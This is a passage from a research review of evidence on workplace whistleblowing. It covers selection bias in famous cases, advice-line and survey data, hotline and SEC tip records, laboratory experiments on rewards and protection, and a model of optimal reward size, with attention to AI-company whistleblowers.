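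Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four obtained it, though two later lost it. This figure is weak evidence about whistleblowers in general because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. By contrast, AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which was compiled differently, lists 16 anonymous cases about AI safety from a single year, more than all the named cases that the group had documented over nearly a decade. However, AIWI's anonymous cases are mostly press stories with unnamed sources, and some of those sources were government officials rather than employees of the AI company.

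### What five famous cases can tell us about the other 95

Anonymity is an obvious example of selection on the outcome, but the same problem affects motives and retaliation. Suppose that 100 employees each see a danger, and that five of them become famous for reporting it. A researcher studies the five and finds that four acted from conscience. It is tempting to conclude that conscience makes people speak up, but this depends on the other 95, whom the researcher has not studied. Here are two possibilities:

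| | If 76 of the other 95 felt the same pull of conscience | If only 19 of the other 95 did |
|---|---|---|
| Became famous, among people who felt it | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Became famous, among people who did not | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 77 (1%) |

The researcher would see the same five people in both columns, even though conscience makes no difference in the first and makes someone about 13 times as likely to become a famous whistleblower in the second.

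The five also don't show what the other 95 did. Perhaps 80 stayed silent, or perhaps 75 told a manager who fixed the problem. A company would need to encourage its staff to speak in the first case but could mostly leave them alone in the second.

The rate of retaliation is also uncertain. If three of the five famous whistleblowers suffered retaliation, the rate among them is 60%. But if another 30 people reported quietly and only three of them suffered retaliation, the rate among everyone who reported is 6 in 35, or 17%. Retaliation can make a case famous, because a dismissal gives the employee a reason to go public and gives journalists a better story.

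The five are useful for showing what can happen, and how. One engineer fired for a careful internal report is enough to show that following the procedure does not always protect people. Detailed accounts can also show where a warning stalled. But the five are poor evidence of how often warnings work. AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* reports that all its named cases affected the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and a case without public scrutiny would be unlikely to appear in such a collection.

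A better design includes people who stayed silent. Henik (2015), in *Understanding whistle-blowing*, drew 60 episodes from interviews with 50 people, including both whistleblowers and "inactive observers", and found two paths that could lead to whistleblowing. Such a comparison can show how the groups differ, but not how common silence is, because the researcher decides how many of each to interview.

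### Callers to an advice line

*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2019) is a study of people who were mostly not famous. It uses advisers' notes on 1,000 callers to Public Concern at Work, a British charity now called Protect, from August 2009 to December 2010. In 868 of these cases the caller had already raised a concern with someone, and the researchers could trace as many as four attempts to raise it.

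| Attempt | Cases | Internal | External | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Second | 484 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Third | 142 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45% | 50% | 5% |

About half of the callers went first to their line manager, and another 22% to someone more senior. Those who raised their concern again tended to choose someone more independent, who might still be inside the organisation. Few began with a specialist channel such as a compliance office or hotline, and none of the 113 unskilled workers did. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that manual workers may see these channels as part of management.

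Among callers whose notes recorded a result, only 16% said that their first report had stopped the wrongdoing or led to an investigation they had confidence in. The figure was 11% for reports to line managers. Reports to regulators succeeded more often, for 10 of the 19 callers who went to one first and 19 of the 32 who went to one second. But callers may have taken stronger or more serious concerns to regulators, so the other reports might not have fared as well there. Most of the successes with regulators were only investigations that callers had confidence in. Of the 32 callers who went to a regulator second, just two said that the wrongdoing had stopped.

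The advice line has the opposite bias to a list of famous whistleblowers, because people whose reports succeed have little reason to ask for advice. An engineer whose manager fixes a faulty brake the same week is unlikely to call, so the 16% probably understates how often internal reports work. The other two studies would also miss that engineer, because the case led to no lawsuit or press coverage.

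The figures on retaliation also need care. The notes on only 331 cases described how managers responded to the first report. In those cases, 29% of the callers lost their jobs, 64% suffered some other reprisal and 7% received support. If nobody in the other 537 cases lost their job, only 11% of all the callers would have done so. The true share could be anywhere from 11% to 29%, or higher, since advisers may not have written everything down. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think that most of the other 537 called because their reports had achieved nothing.

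### How far to trust stated motives

All 26 drug-industry whistleblowers said that the prospect of money had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit. Eleven cited integrity, seven public safety, seven justice and five self-protection, and some gave more than one reason. Lawyers who defend companies were sceptical. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) dismissed the research as "really a summary of conversations". The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) found the conclusion about money hard to accept and pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from drug company settlements in December 2010.

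Ven-a-Care is a poor guide to employees' motives because it was a business that reported several drug companies from outside and had no job with them to lose. But the sceptics were right to want more evidence than the whistleblowers' own accounts. Kesselheim and colleagues themselves warned that interviewees may have given answers that made them look good.

The insiders' actions are better evidence of their motives than their own explanations. Most complained internally first, which gave the company a chance to stop the fraud before there was a lawsuit they could profit from, and few had planned to bring a qui tam suit. Money therefore probably doesn't explain most of the first reports. It may have mattered more later, when they had to decide whether to sue and whether to continue the case for years.

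Beri and Baker tried to correct for flattering accounts by comparing several people's versions of events and considering what each had to gain. They argue that biased reporting does not explain their result. Yet they found no whistleblower who clearly lacked a moral motive, since the four outside the 87% were all unclear cases. If nearly everyone who reports has some moral motive, that does not help predict who will report. They could identify morality as the only motive in just two of the 30 cases.

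Interviewees may also misremember their motives. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe an earlier American study by Rothschild and Miethe, who interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers and found that many had become one "almost by accident". They had told a manager about a problem, expecting the manager to fix it. The retaliation that followed convinced them they were morally right and made them determined to continue. Someone interviewed years later might therefore sincerely remember the first report as a moral stand when it had been a routine question.

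Most of these whistleblowers probably cared about the wrongdoing, but it is much harder to tell how much this motivated them compared with anger, fear or money. The studies also can't show whether a reward would have persuaded their silent colleagues to speak.

### What recurs across the samples

People usually report internally first. Eighteen of the 22 drug-industry insiders did so, as did 90% of the advice-line callers and 97% of the whistleblowers in an Australian study of public employees that Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite. The figure is only 50% in the famous cases, probably because someone who reports only internally rarely becomes famous.

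Whistleblowers also tend to report outside their organisation when internal reports fail, but fewer do so than the famous cases suggest. The last known recipient of the concern was a regulator or other outside body, such as a professional association, for about 18% of the advice-line callers. Public Concern at Work chose the title *Whistleblowing the inside story* because the great majority of callers only ever report internally.

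Employees who complain to a manager first find it harder to stay anonymous later. Courts kept the drug-industry suits under seal, but some whistleblowers had already complained to their managers and were obvious suspects. Most of the advice-line callers who used a hotline or compliance office had also told a manager first. A channel that promises confidentiality may therefore offer little protection by the time someone uses it, unless investigators assume that managers can guess who reported.

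Retaliation is common in every sample, but the rates vary widely. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies. At the lower end, 37% of the identified whistleblowers in a study of employees at an American military base had suffered some form of retaliation. At the upper end, 69% of Rothschild and Miethe's whistleblowers had lost their jobs or had to retire. Rothschild and Miethe found their interviewees through a support group that the whistleblowers had asked for advice, and people in trouble are more likely to ask. The same bias affects Protect's *Wrongdoing ignored and those who speak up victimised at alarming levels*, which reports that 71% of callers in 2025 said they had been victimised or dismissed, or had resigned, after speaking up. Retaliation is a serious risk for an employee deciding whether to report a danger, but the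 71% figure is not a reliable estimate of how likely it is.

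## Surveys, hotline logs and fraud records: how often people report and what changes it

To estimate how often employees report wrongdoing and how often they suffer for it, researchers need surveys of employees in general, including those who saw something and said nothing. Companies' hotline logs and regulators' records are narrower, but they include many thousands of reports that never made the news. Most of these data concern fraud, harassment and other breaches of company rules, and very few concern dangerous products, so they are better evidence of what makes people report than of whether reporting makes a product safer.

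### How many see misconduct, report it and suffer for it

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American non-profit, has surveyed workers about misconduct since 1994. In its latest American survey, conducted in 2023 with more than 2,800 employees, 46% said they had observed misconduct (ECI, 2025). Of those, 64% reported it, and 49% of those who reported it thought they had suffered retaliation. At these rates, in a company of 1,000 employees, 460 would have seen misconduct, about 294 would have reported it, and about 144 would believe they had been punished for reporting it.

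ECI combined 26 types of misconduct in its worldwide results, so an employee who reports a colleague's false expense claim but stays silent about a faked safety test may appear in those results as someone who speaks up.

The retaliation figure measures what employees perceived, and they often can't know why they got a bad review. It also changes too quickly to be a good measure of how employers behave. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reported a rate of 22% in 2013 and 44% in 2017. ECI's chief executive told Corporate Compliance Insights that it was nearly 80% in 2020, and it then fell to 49% in 2023. American managers are unlikely to have changed their behavior that much that fast, so changes in the questions, or in who answered them, probably explain some of the difference.

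The trend in reporting is doubtful too. ECI now says reporting fell from 75% in 2017 to 64% in 2023, but in 2018 it gave the 2017 figure as 69%.

Other surveys give different figures. The Institute of Business Ethics and a partner surveyed over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, and only 25% had been aware of misconduct in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). ECI's worldwide reporting rate for 2023 was 72%. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, found that half of the employees who witness misconduct don't report it, even though these companies cared enough about ethics to measure it. In each survey, at least a quarter of the people who saw misconduct didn't report it.

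### Intending to report and reporting

People who say they would report misconduct may keep quiet when they see it, some perhaps because they overestimated their courage. Studies of intentions and studies of actual reports also tend to cover different people. Anyone can answer a hypothetical question, but people who have seen misconduct are more likely to work in badly run companies, where reporting is riskier and less likely to achieve anything.

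The gap between what people say they would do and what they do matters for research because asking about an imaginary case is much easier than finding real ones. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran compared the two kinds of study in *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported.

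Someone answering a questionnaire may think only about the few facts given, such as how serious the wrongdoing is and whether the boss is supportive. A real employee also has a mortgage, a friend on the team and some doubt about what the test results mean. So if ethics training makes staff more willing to report in a questionnaire, the company should expect a smaller effect on what they do. The meta-analysis also found that workplace context was the best predictor of retaliation, which suggests that changing how managers respond would help more than trying to hire braver employees.

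### Who exposes corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied actual disclosures in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They began with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets. When a serious fraud at such a company comes to light, the share price usually falls and lawyers almost always sue, so these lawsuits are a fairly complete record of the large frauds that became known. They excluded suits that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, because these were more likely to be groundless. This left 216 cases from 1996 to 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. The researchers then read the press coverage of each case to find out who first revealed the fraud.

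No single group dominated in exposing fraud. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed more than either auditors or the SEC, even though detecting fraud was not their job. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or lost responsibilities as a result.

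The researchers then tested whether money made a difference by comparing health care with other industries. Health care employees could often bring a qui tam suit because the government pays for much of American health care, while employees in most other industries rarely could. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. The sample included few health care companies, but the difference was statistically significant.

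This is good evidence that rewards affect who exposes a fraud, but it doesn't show that they increase the number of frauds exposed. Suppose that in an industry without rewards, employees expose 14 frauds and other people expose 86. With a reward, the employees' share would rise to 41% if they exposed 60 frauds and other people still exposed 86. But it would also rise to 41% if employees exposed 27 of those 86 frauds first, and the total would still be 100. Health care may also differ in other ways. Many employees there handle bills and patients' records, and some may report because they are worried about patients. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the researchers decide who is offered a reward.

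The Justice Department relies on insiders even more heavily. KFF Health News' *Whistle-Blower Lawsuits Helped Recover At Least $9.3B From Health Care Providers* summarised an analysis from around 2008, which found that whistleblowers started about 90% of the department's health care fraud cases. That figure is higher partly because it covers cases that the department brought, which usually reach it through qui tam suits.

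All these percentages leave out frauds that nobody exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many there were by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and this extra scrutiny exposed more frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) they concluded that normally only about a third of frauds are detected. If so, the 17% that employees exposed is a share of that third, and the cases that insiders knew about but never reported are among the rest.

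### What a hotline log can show

Fraud cases show what happens when a warning leaves the company, but most warnings stay inside, where outsiders can rarely count them. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained data from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. They analysed nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Of the people who stated their connection to the company, 92% were employees.

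More than half of the reports (54.9%) were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, which includes bribery and falsified records, 11.8% concerned misuse of company property, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% were about accounting, although the law requiring these hotlines was a response to accounting scandals. Product safety had no separate category, so an engineer's warning about a battery might have been filed under business integrity or left unclassified.

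Companies that received more reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and paid less in government fines and settlements. In an earlier draft of the research, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), companies whose hotline activity was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its hotline more actively than five-sixths of the others.

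Their explanation is that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it becomes expensive. For example, a company that acts on the first complaint about a supervisor harassing staff may avoid five later complaints and a lawsuit. The result also counts against the idea that more reports simply mean more wrongdoing, since companies with more wrongdoing should face more lawsuits.

But the hotline may not be what reduces the lawsuits. Stubben and Welch controlled for other differences between companies that they could measure, but nobody assigned companies to use their hotlines more or less. A well-run company may both encourage staff to call and treat customers and workers decently, in which case it would have fewer lawsuits even without a hotline. The more active companies were also more profitable, and Financial Advisor reported that profitable companies have more to spend on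 good governance in general. The prospect of lawsuits could also reduce reporting, because managers who expect to be sued have a reason to discourage reports that a court could order the company to hand over.

The researchers could not read the text of the reports, so they could not tell whether serious reports mattered more than trivial ones. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* rightly describes the link between hotline use and profits as a correlation.

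### Reading high and low counts

Executives often mistake a low number of reports for a good sign. Compliance officers told the researchers that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports, according to an article on NAVEX's website, which adds that a company can easily reach it by not telling employees about the hotline. NAVEX sells hotlines and benefits when people think well of them, but ECI's survey supports its point. At the survey's rates, a company with 1,000 employees should expect nearly 300 people to report something. Many of them would tell a manager instead of calling a hotline. Even so, if a company of that size has an empty hotline log, its staff probably don't use the hotline, and the empty log shows very little about whether they have anything to report.

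The number of reports alone doesn't show whether a company is healthy, because it depends on both how many problems employees see and what share of them they report. Suppose employees at one company see 100 problems and report 40% of them, while employees at another see 400 and report 10%. Each company receives 40 reports, but management hasn't heard about 60 problems at the first company and 360 at the second.

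The two companies could find this out with an anonymous survey that asks employees whether they saw a problem and whether they reported it. The survey would also help explain changes in the number of reports over time. If reports fall by half after a well-known critic is dismissed, but just as many employees say they have seen problems, fear is a likely explanation. If fewer employees say they have seen problems, the company may have fixed something. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart if an AI company published only the number of reports it received.

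### Making dismissal less costly

In surveys, employees regularly say they fear losing their jobs, but this doesn't show how many more would report if they were less afraid. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using unemployment insurance, which replaces part of people's wages after they lose a job. When a state greatly increases these payments, workers there lose less income if they are dismissed, but the factories are just as dangerous as before. If workers then complain more, the likely reason is that some had been keeping quiet to protect their income.

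After large increases in benefits, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints were not mostly groundless. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. This makes an unrelated change in the state's economy a less plausible explanation, because there is no obvious reason it would affect those companies most.

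An earlier summary of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No state has such a law, so the figure is an extrapolation from the effect of larger benefits. If the figure is roughly right, fear of dismissal prevents about 37 complaints for every 100 that the regulator receives. That fear probably does not explain all the silence, since people also keep quiet because they expect nothing to change or don't want to get a colleague into trouble.

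This is stronger causal evidence than the hotline study or the comparison of health care with other industries. It is also more relevant to dangerous products, because it concerns physical danger and an agency that can send an inspector. But the people who complained about a factory were often in danger themselves, whereas an engineer who reports a faulty car may never drive one. Highly paid staff would also need a different kind of help, because unemployment benefits replace a much smaller share of a senior engineer's pay than of a factory worker's and don't protect against a lawsuit or a damaged reputation in the industry.

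### Tips and awards at the SEC

Many more people report to the SEC than receive money from it. The agency's reward programme is open to outsiders as well as employees and pays only when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted about 27,000 tips and 48 people rewarded. In fiscal 2024 there were about 24,980 tips and 47 people rewarded.

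Two people sent a large share of these tips. They sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, and about 12,000 in 2025.

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two frequent senders | From everyone else | People rewarded | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 11,000 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 25,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
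| 2025 | 27,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

The total therefore rose by about 7,000 in 2024, although everyone else sent no more than before. It rose by only 2,000 in 2025, when everyone else sent about a third more. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have placed the growth in 2024 instead of 2025.

Awards vary even more because a few big cases dominate them. One person received nearly half of the money awarded in 2023. The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

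A tip can be accurate and still earn no award, so dividing 48 by 27,000 does not give the share of tips that are true. Awards usually come years after the tip. An accurate tip may also concern a small violation, repeat what the agency already knows, or describe something another agency regulates. The SEC turned down 275 people who claimed awards in 2025, and one reason it gives for denials is that its staff never used the claimant's information. In one case that year, the whistleblower had helped a great deal but at first received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money from the wrongdoer.

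Even so, most tips do not lead to an enforcement action. The SEC (2026) brought 235 standalone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. If each had started with a different tip, those tips would still be fewer than 2% of the 15,000 sent the year before by everyone except the two frequent senders.

### Staff and false alarms

An agency that receives so many tips may need more people to investigate them than to sort them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 of those 15,000 tips describe a serious violation. Reviewers spend half an hour on each tip and pass on 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the rest. Investigators then receive 1,740 tips, of which 270, or about one in six, are serious. Reviewing all the tips takes about four people working full-time for a year. If investigators spend a week on each tip passed to them, the agency needs almost 40 investigators as well.

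An agency with fewer than 40 investigators has to screen tips more strictly. If stricter reviewers passed on only 5% of the weak tips and 70% of the serious ones, the investigators' work would fall by almost half, but the agency would miss 90 serious violations instead of 30. Understaffing therefore slows the agency down and also leads reviewers to reject good warnings.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst outside Bernard Madoff's investment firm, repeatedly warned the SEC from 2000 onwards that Madoff was running a fraud. The agency's inspector general later found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff and had never investigated them competently. The fraud collapsed in December 2008, when Madoff confessed to his sons.

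Lawyers who represent whistleblowers are worried about SEC staffing again. Outten & Golden described the agency in 2026 as having a lean enforcement staff and being forced to "do more with less". The firm earns money from whistleblowers' cases, but the concern is reasonable, particularly as tips are only part of the agency's work. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to Orrick InfoBytes (2026).

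People are also less likely to report when earlier tips have been neglected. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees are often unaware of regulators' programmes or unsure whether a regulator will investigate. Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff and money to process its tips, partly so that people will keep sending them.

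### From fraud to dangerous products

A fraud investigator can often check a tip by comparing a company's statements with its records. Someone investigating a dangerous product may have to test it, and experts may still disagree about the result. A product safety agency would therefore probably need more time and more specialised staff for each tip than the SEC does, though it would probably receive fewer tips. Wrongly dismissing a tip could also do irreversible harm, such as a fatal crash, whereas a court can partly restore the money investors may lose when the SEC makes the same mistake.

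Rewards are also harder to apply. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, but a company that heeds a warning and fixes its product before anyone is hurt may pay no penalty. A whistleblower could therefore receive less for preventing harm than for reporting it afterwards.

The federal road safety agency does reward whistleblowers who report vehicle defects. In 2021 it made its first award, of more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported in 2016 that the company was not recalling faulty engines as it should. Hyundai had fired him. His case shows that such a programme can pay for a warning about a physical danger, but he waited five years, and the award depended on penalties Hyundai and its affiliate Kia paid for acting too late.

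## Experiments and economic models: money, protection and conscience

Kim Gwang-ho received more than $24 million for reporting defects in Hyundai's engines, but nobody knows whether he would have come forward without the prospect of an award. Laboratory experiments can measure how money affects people's willingness to report, though participants risk a few euros rather than their careers. Economists have also used models to work out how large a reward should be.

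### A whistleblowing game

In *Whistleblowing*, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) put 505 participants at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg into groups of five. Everyone started with 100 points, worth €5. One player, the potential wrongdoer, could keep this equal division or switch to an unequal one. The switch raised the wrongdoer and a beneficiary to 120 points each, cut a victim to 60 and left a bystander at 100. The fifth player, the authority, kept 100 points and did not know what the wrongdoer had chosen. The computer then picked the beneficiary, the bystander or the victim, who could pay 6 points (30 cents) to tell the authority. An authority who learned of the switch could take points from the wrongdoer.

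The instructions used neutral language. Players said in advance whether they would report a switch, so the researchers had answers even from groups where nobody switched. Some groups played with no incentive. In others, players earned a reward for reporting or paid a fine for staying silent, and in one version the instructions simply stated that players were obliged to report. The table gives the share who chose to report.

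| | Beneficiary | Bystander | Victim | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Obligation only | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of 10 points | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

Each figure for a single role comes from only 15 to 18 people, so only the large differences are informative. Most victims reported without any incentive, and money made the greatest difference to people with no grievance. Employees of a company that sells a dangerous product are often in the beneficiary's position, because their pay depends on its sales. The obligation cost little and had some effect even though nobody enforced it.

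Fines worked slightly better than rewards, but they would be hard to use outside the laboratory. As Schmolke and Utikal point out, an authority that needs whistleblowers usually doesn't know who saw the wrongdoing and kept quiet. A fine could also discourage someone who has already been silent for a year from reporting, since a late report would reveal the delay.

Wrongdoing did not fall when reporting rose. One of the 17 potential wrongdoers made the switch when there was no incentive to report, compared with six of 18 when reporters could earn 50 points. The numbers are too small to show that rewards encouraged misconduct, but there is no sign that rewards deterred it.

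In a second experiment, with 364 participants, Schmolke and Utikal varied how the switch affected the authority. When the authority also lost points, 76% of victims reported. The share fell to 44% when the authority was unaffected and 41% when it gained. Authorities that gained took about 8 points from the wrongdoer on average, compared with 62 for unaffected authorities and 73 for those that lost. An internal reporting channel may have the same weakness if it leads to a manager whose bonus depends on launching the product.

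### Loyalty and an audience

Real employees know the person they would report, and other people judge them for doing it. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) added both features in an experiment with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each small "firm" had a manager and two employees, who first solved problems together for shared earnings so that they would feel some loyalty to each other. The manager could then break a rule to double the firm's shared fund, which cost each of six "members of the public" $1. The employees received part of the fund, so they benefited from the offence.

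Reporting the manager cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the offence cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
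| Public unaware of its loss, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth. The prospect of an audience seemed to discourage reporting when the public did not know that the offence had harmed them, perhaps because employees expected to look like snitches. When the public knew and there was a reward, the prospect of an audience encouraged reporting.

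The public did not treat paid whistleblowers as greedy. Nobody sent a frown to a whistleblower who had earned a reward. Among those who knew about their loss, 63% sent a smiling face to a rewarded whistleblower and 39% to an unrewarded one, though that difference could be due to chance.

### Does payment displace conscience?

Offering money may make some people less willing to report wrongdoing that they would otherwise have reported for moral reasons. They may feel that payment turns a duty into a transaction, or fear that others will doubt their motives. Economists call this crowding out. Beri and Baker found some moral motive in nearly all the famous cases they studied, so a reward that weakened such motives could do harm.

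Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found some support for this worry in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), a survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees. Participants imagined discovering fraud by their employer under laws that either offered protection, imposed a duty to report, fined people for silence, or paid a high or low reward. The law made little difference to the answers of people with strong moral motives, while those with weak ones were most willing to report when the rewards or fines were high. Feldman and Lobel concluded that money may be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, for offences that people already find outrageous. But participants also predicted that they would report more readily than others would, which suggests that they were flattering themselves. Schmolke and Utikal consider the differences between the legal settings too small to settle policy questions.

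Stefano Fiorin's 2023 field experiment is stronger evidence because it recorded what people did. Employees of Afghanistan's education ministry could report absent colleagues in confidence. When they believed the colleagues might be punished, payment lowered reporting from 15% to 10%. When Fiorin promised that the government would never see the reports, payment raised reporting from 6% to 12%. The employees apparently objected to being paid only when their report could hurt a colleague.

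Most laboratory results, however, suggest that rewards increase reporting. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, even the small reward raised reporting, including among victims, who already had the strongest motive. Breuer's 2013 experiment on tax evasion found that larger rewards produced more reports, with little sign that money displaced conscience. Butler and colleagues suggest that such displacement might explain the one setting in which their reward did not increase reporting, but they had not designed the experiment to test this. The sample in that setting was also very small, with five of 22 employees reporting without a reward and five of 24 with one. According to Beri and Baker, a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier found that rewards generally increase reporting, but that the evidence on displacement is conflicting.

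The size and certainty of the payment help reconcile the results. In both laboratory games the reward was certain and more than covered the cost of reporting, so moral motivation could have weakened considerably without reducing the number of reports. Real awards are uncertain and arrive years later, so they may not make up for even a modest loss of moral motivation. Payment also seems more likely to displace moral motivation when the report will hurt a particular colleague, as in Fiorin's study, than when it will cost a large company money. An engineer who knows who approved a faulty part may feel more like the Afghan employees in that study.

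Conscience can also discourage reporting when people see loyalty as a moral duty. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, and that encouraging participants to put fairness first also made them more willing. A company that constantly asks its staff for loyalty may therefore discourage reports without threatening anyone.

### Protection and false reports

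Protection makes reporting less risky, and it can do this for false reports as well as true ones. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, tested this with 147 students in Hamburg. A manager could embezzle money at a third person's expense, and an employee could report it. The manager then decided whether to entrust money to the employee, which could benefit both, or to take some of the employee's money. In some rounds, immunity prevented the manager from taking money from an employee who had reported. In some sessions, reports were anonymous until the end of the round.

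| | No protection | Immunity and anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who would report embezzlement | 72% | 89% |
| Employees who would report an innocent manager | 13% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 8% |
| Managers who entrusted money to the employee | 30% | 17% |

Protection greatly reduced embezzlement, but most employees (54%) were then willing to accuse an innocent manager. Much of this is explained by the rules of the game, in which any report, true or false, stopped the manager from taking the employee's money, and liars faced no penalty. By contrast, laws that require a reasonable belief do not protect someone who invents an accusation. The field evidence is also more reassuring, since the extra safety complaints that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied led inspectors to find more violations. The experimental result is therefore better read as a warning against protecting reports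 unconditionally than as a forecast of employees' behavior.

The fall in trust is a more plausible drawback. Managers who embezzled and heard no complaint learned that their employees were loyal and were more willing to cooperate with them. When protection deterred the embezzlement, managers lost this evidence of loyalty. Companies depend on people trusting each other with money and information, so this loss could matter even though the loyalty consisted of silence about embezzlement.

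Protection did not reduce wrongdoing in every experiment. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) found that it increased reports without the improvements in detection and deterrence that their model had predicted. Part of the explanation is that reports became less informative under protection, and more reports did not necessarily lead to more investigations. In the Hamburg game, by contrast, every report triggered an investigation that established the truth.

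### How large should a reward be?

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), the economist Yehonatan Givati models how large a reward should be, given what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting and the risk that a reward will encourage false reports. In his model, the best reward does not consistently rise or fall as either of these increases, so a higher risk of false reports does not always call for a smaller reward.

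A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose that a company gains G by breaking the law and pays a penalty S if a report succeeds. A true report succeeds with probability p, and the reporter then receives an award A. Reporting carries a personal cost, such as a damaged career, which varies evenly between employees from zero to C. Leaving conscience aside, an employee reports if the expected award, pA, exceeds their own cost, so the chance of a report is pA/C. The expected penalty for breaking the law is that chance times pS, or p²AS/C. To deter the company, this must be at least as large as G:

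A ≥ GC / (p²S)

The reward must therefore be larger if the company gains more from the offence or employees have more to lose, and it can be smaller if reports are more likely to succeed or the penalty is higher. For example, if the company gains $10 million, the penalty is $100 million, employees' personal costs range up to $2 million and half of true reports succeed, an award of $800,000 is enough.

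Now suppose that employees can also accuse a law-abiding company, and that such reports succeed with probability f. Obeying the law no longer keeps the company safe, so what deters it is only the difference between the two expected penalties:

A ≥ GC / (S(p² − f²))

If 30% of false reports succeed, the necessary award rises from $800,000 to $1.25 million, and at 40% it rises to about $2.2 million. At 45% no award is enough, because an honest company runs nearly the same risk as a dishonest one, so it is better to offer nothing. Better investigation avoids this problem by lowering f, the share of false reports that succeed.

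The same formula helps explain two surprising conclusions in Givati's later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017). A report of a less serious offence may deserve a larger reward, for instance if the penalty is small compared with the company's gain. Two people who provide the same information may need different rewards if one has more to lose than the other.

Beri and Baker cite Givati for the view that the more a whistleblower personally stands to lose, the larger the best reward. This is true only within limits. Beri and Baker themselves note that an award larger than the penalty would invite an employee and the company to stage an offence and share the profit. And if reporting ruins people, paying them to do it may do society more harm than good, so the money could be better spent on reducing retaliation. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports,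 and Corporate Fraud*, conclude that when retaliation is severe, rewards should be larger and penalties for fraudulent reports tougher.

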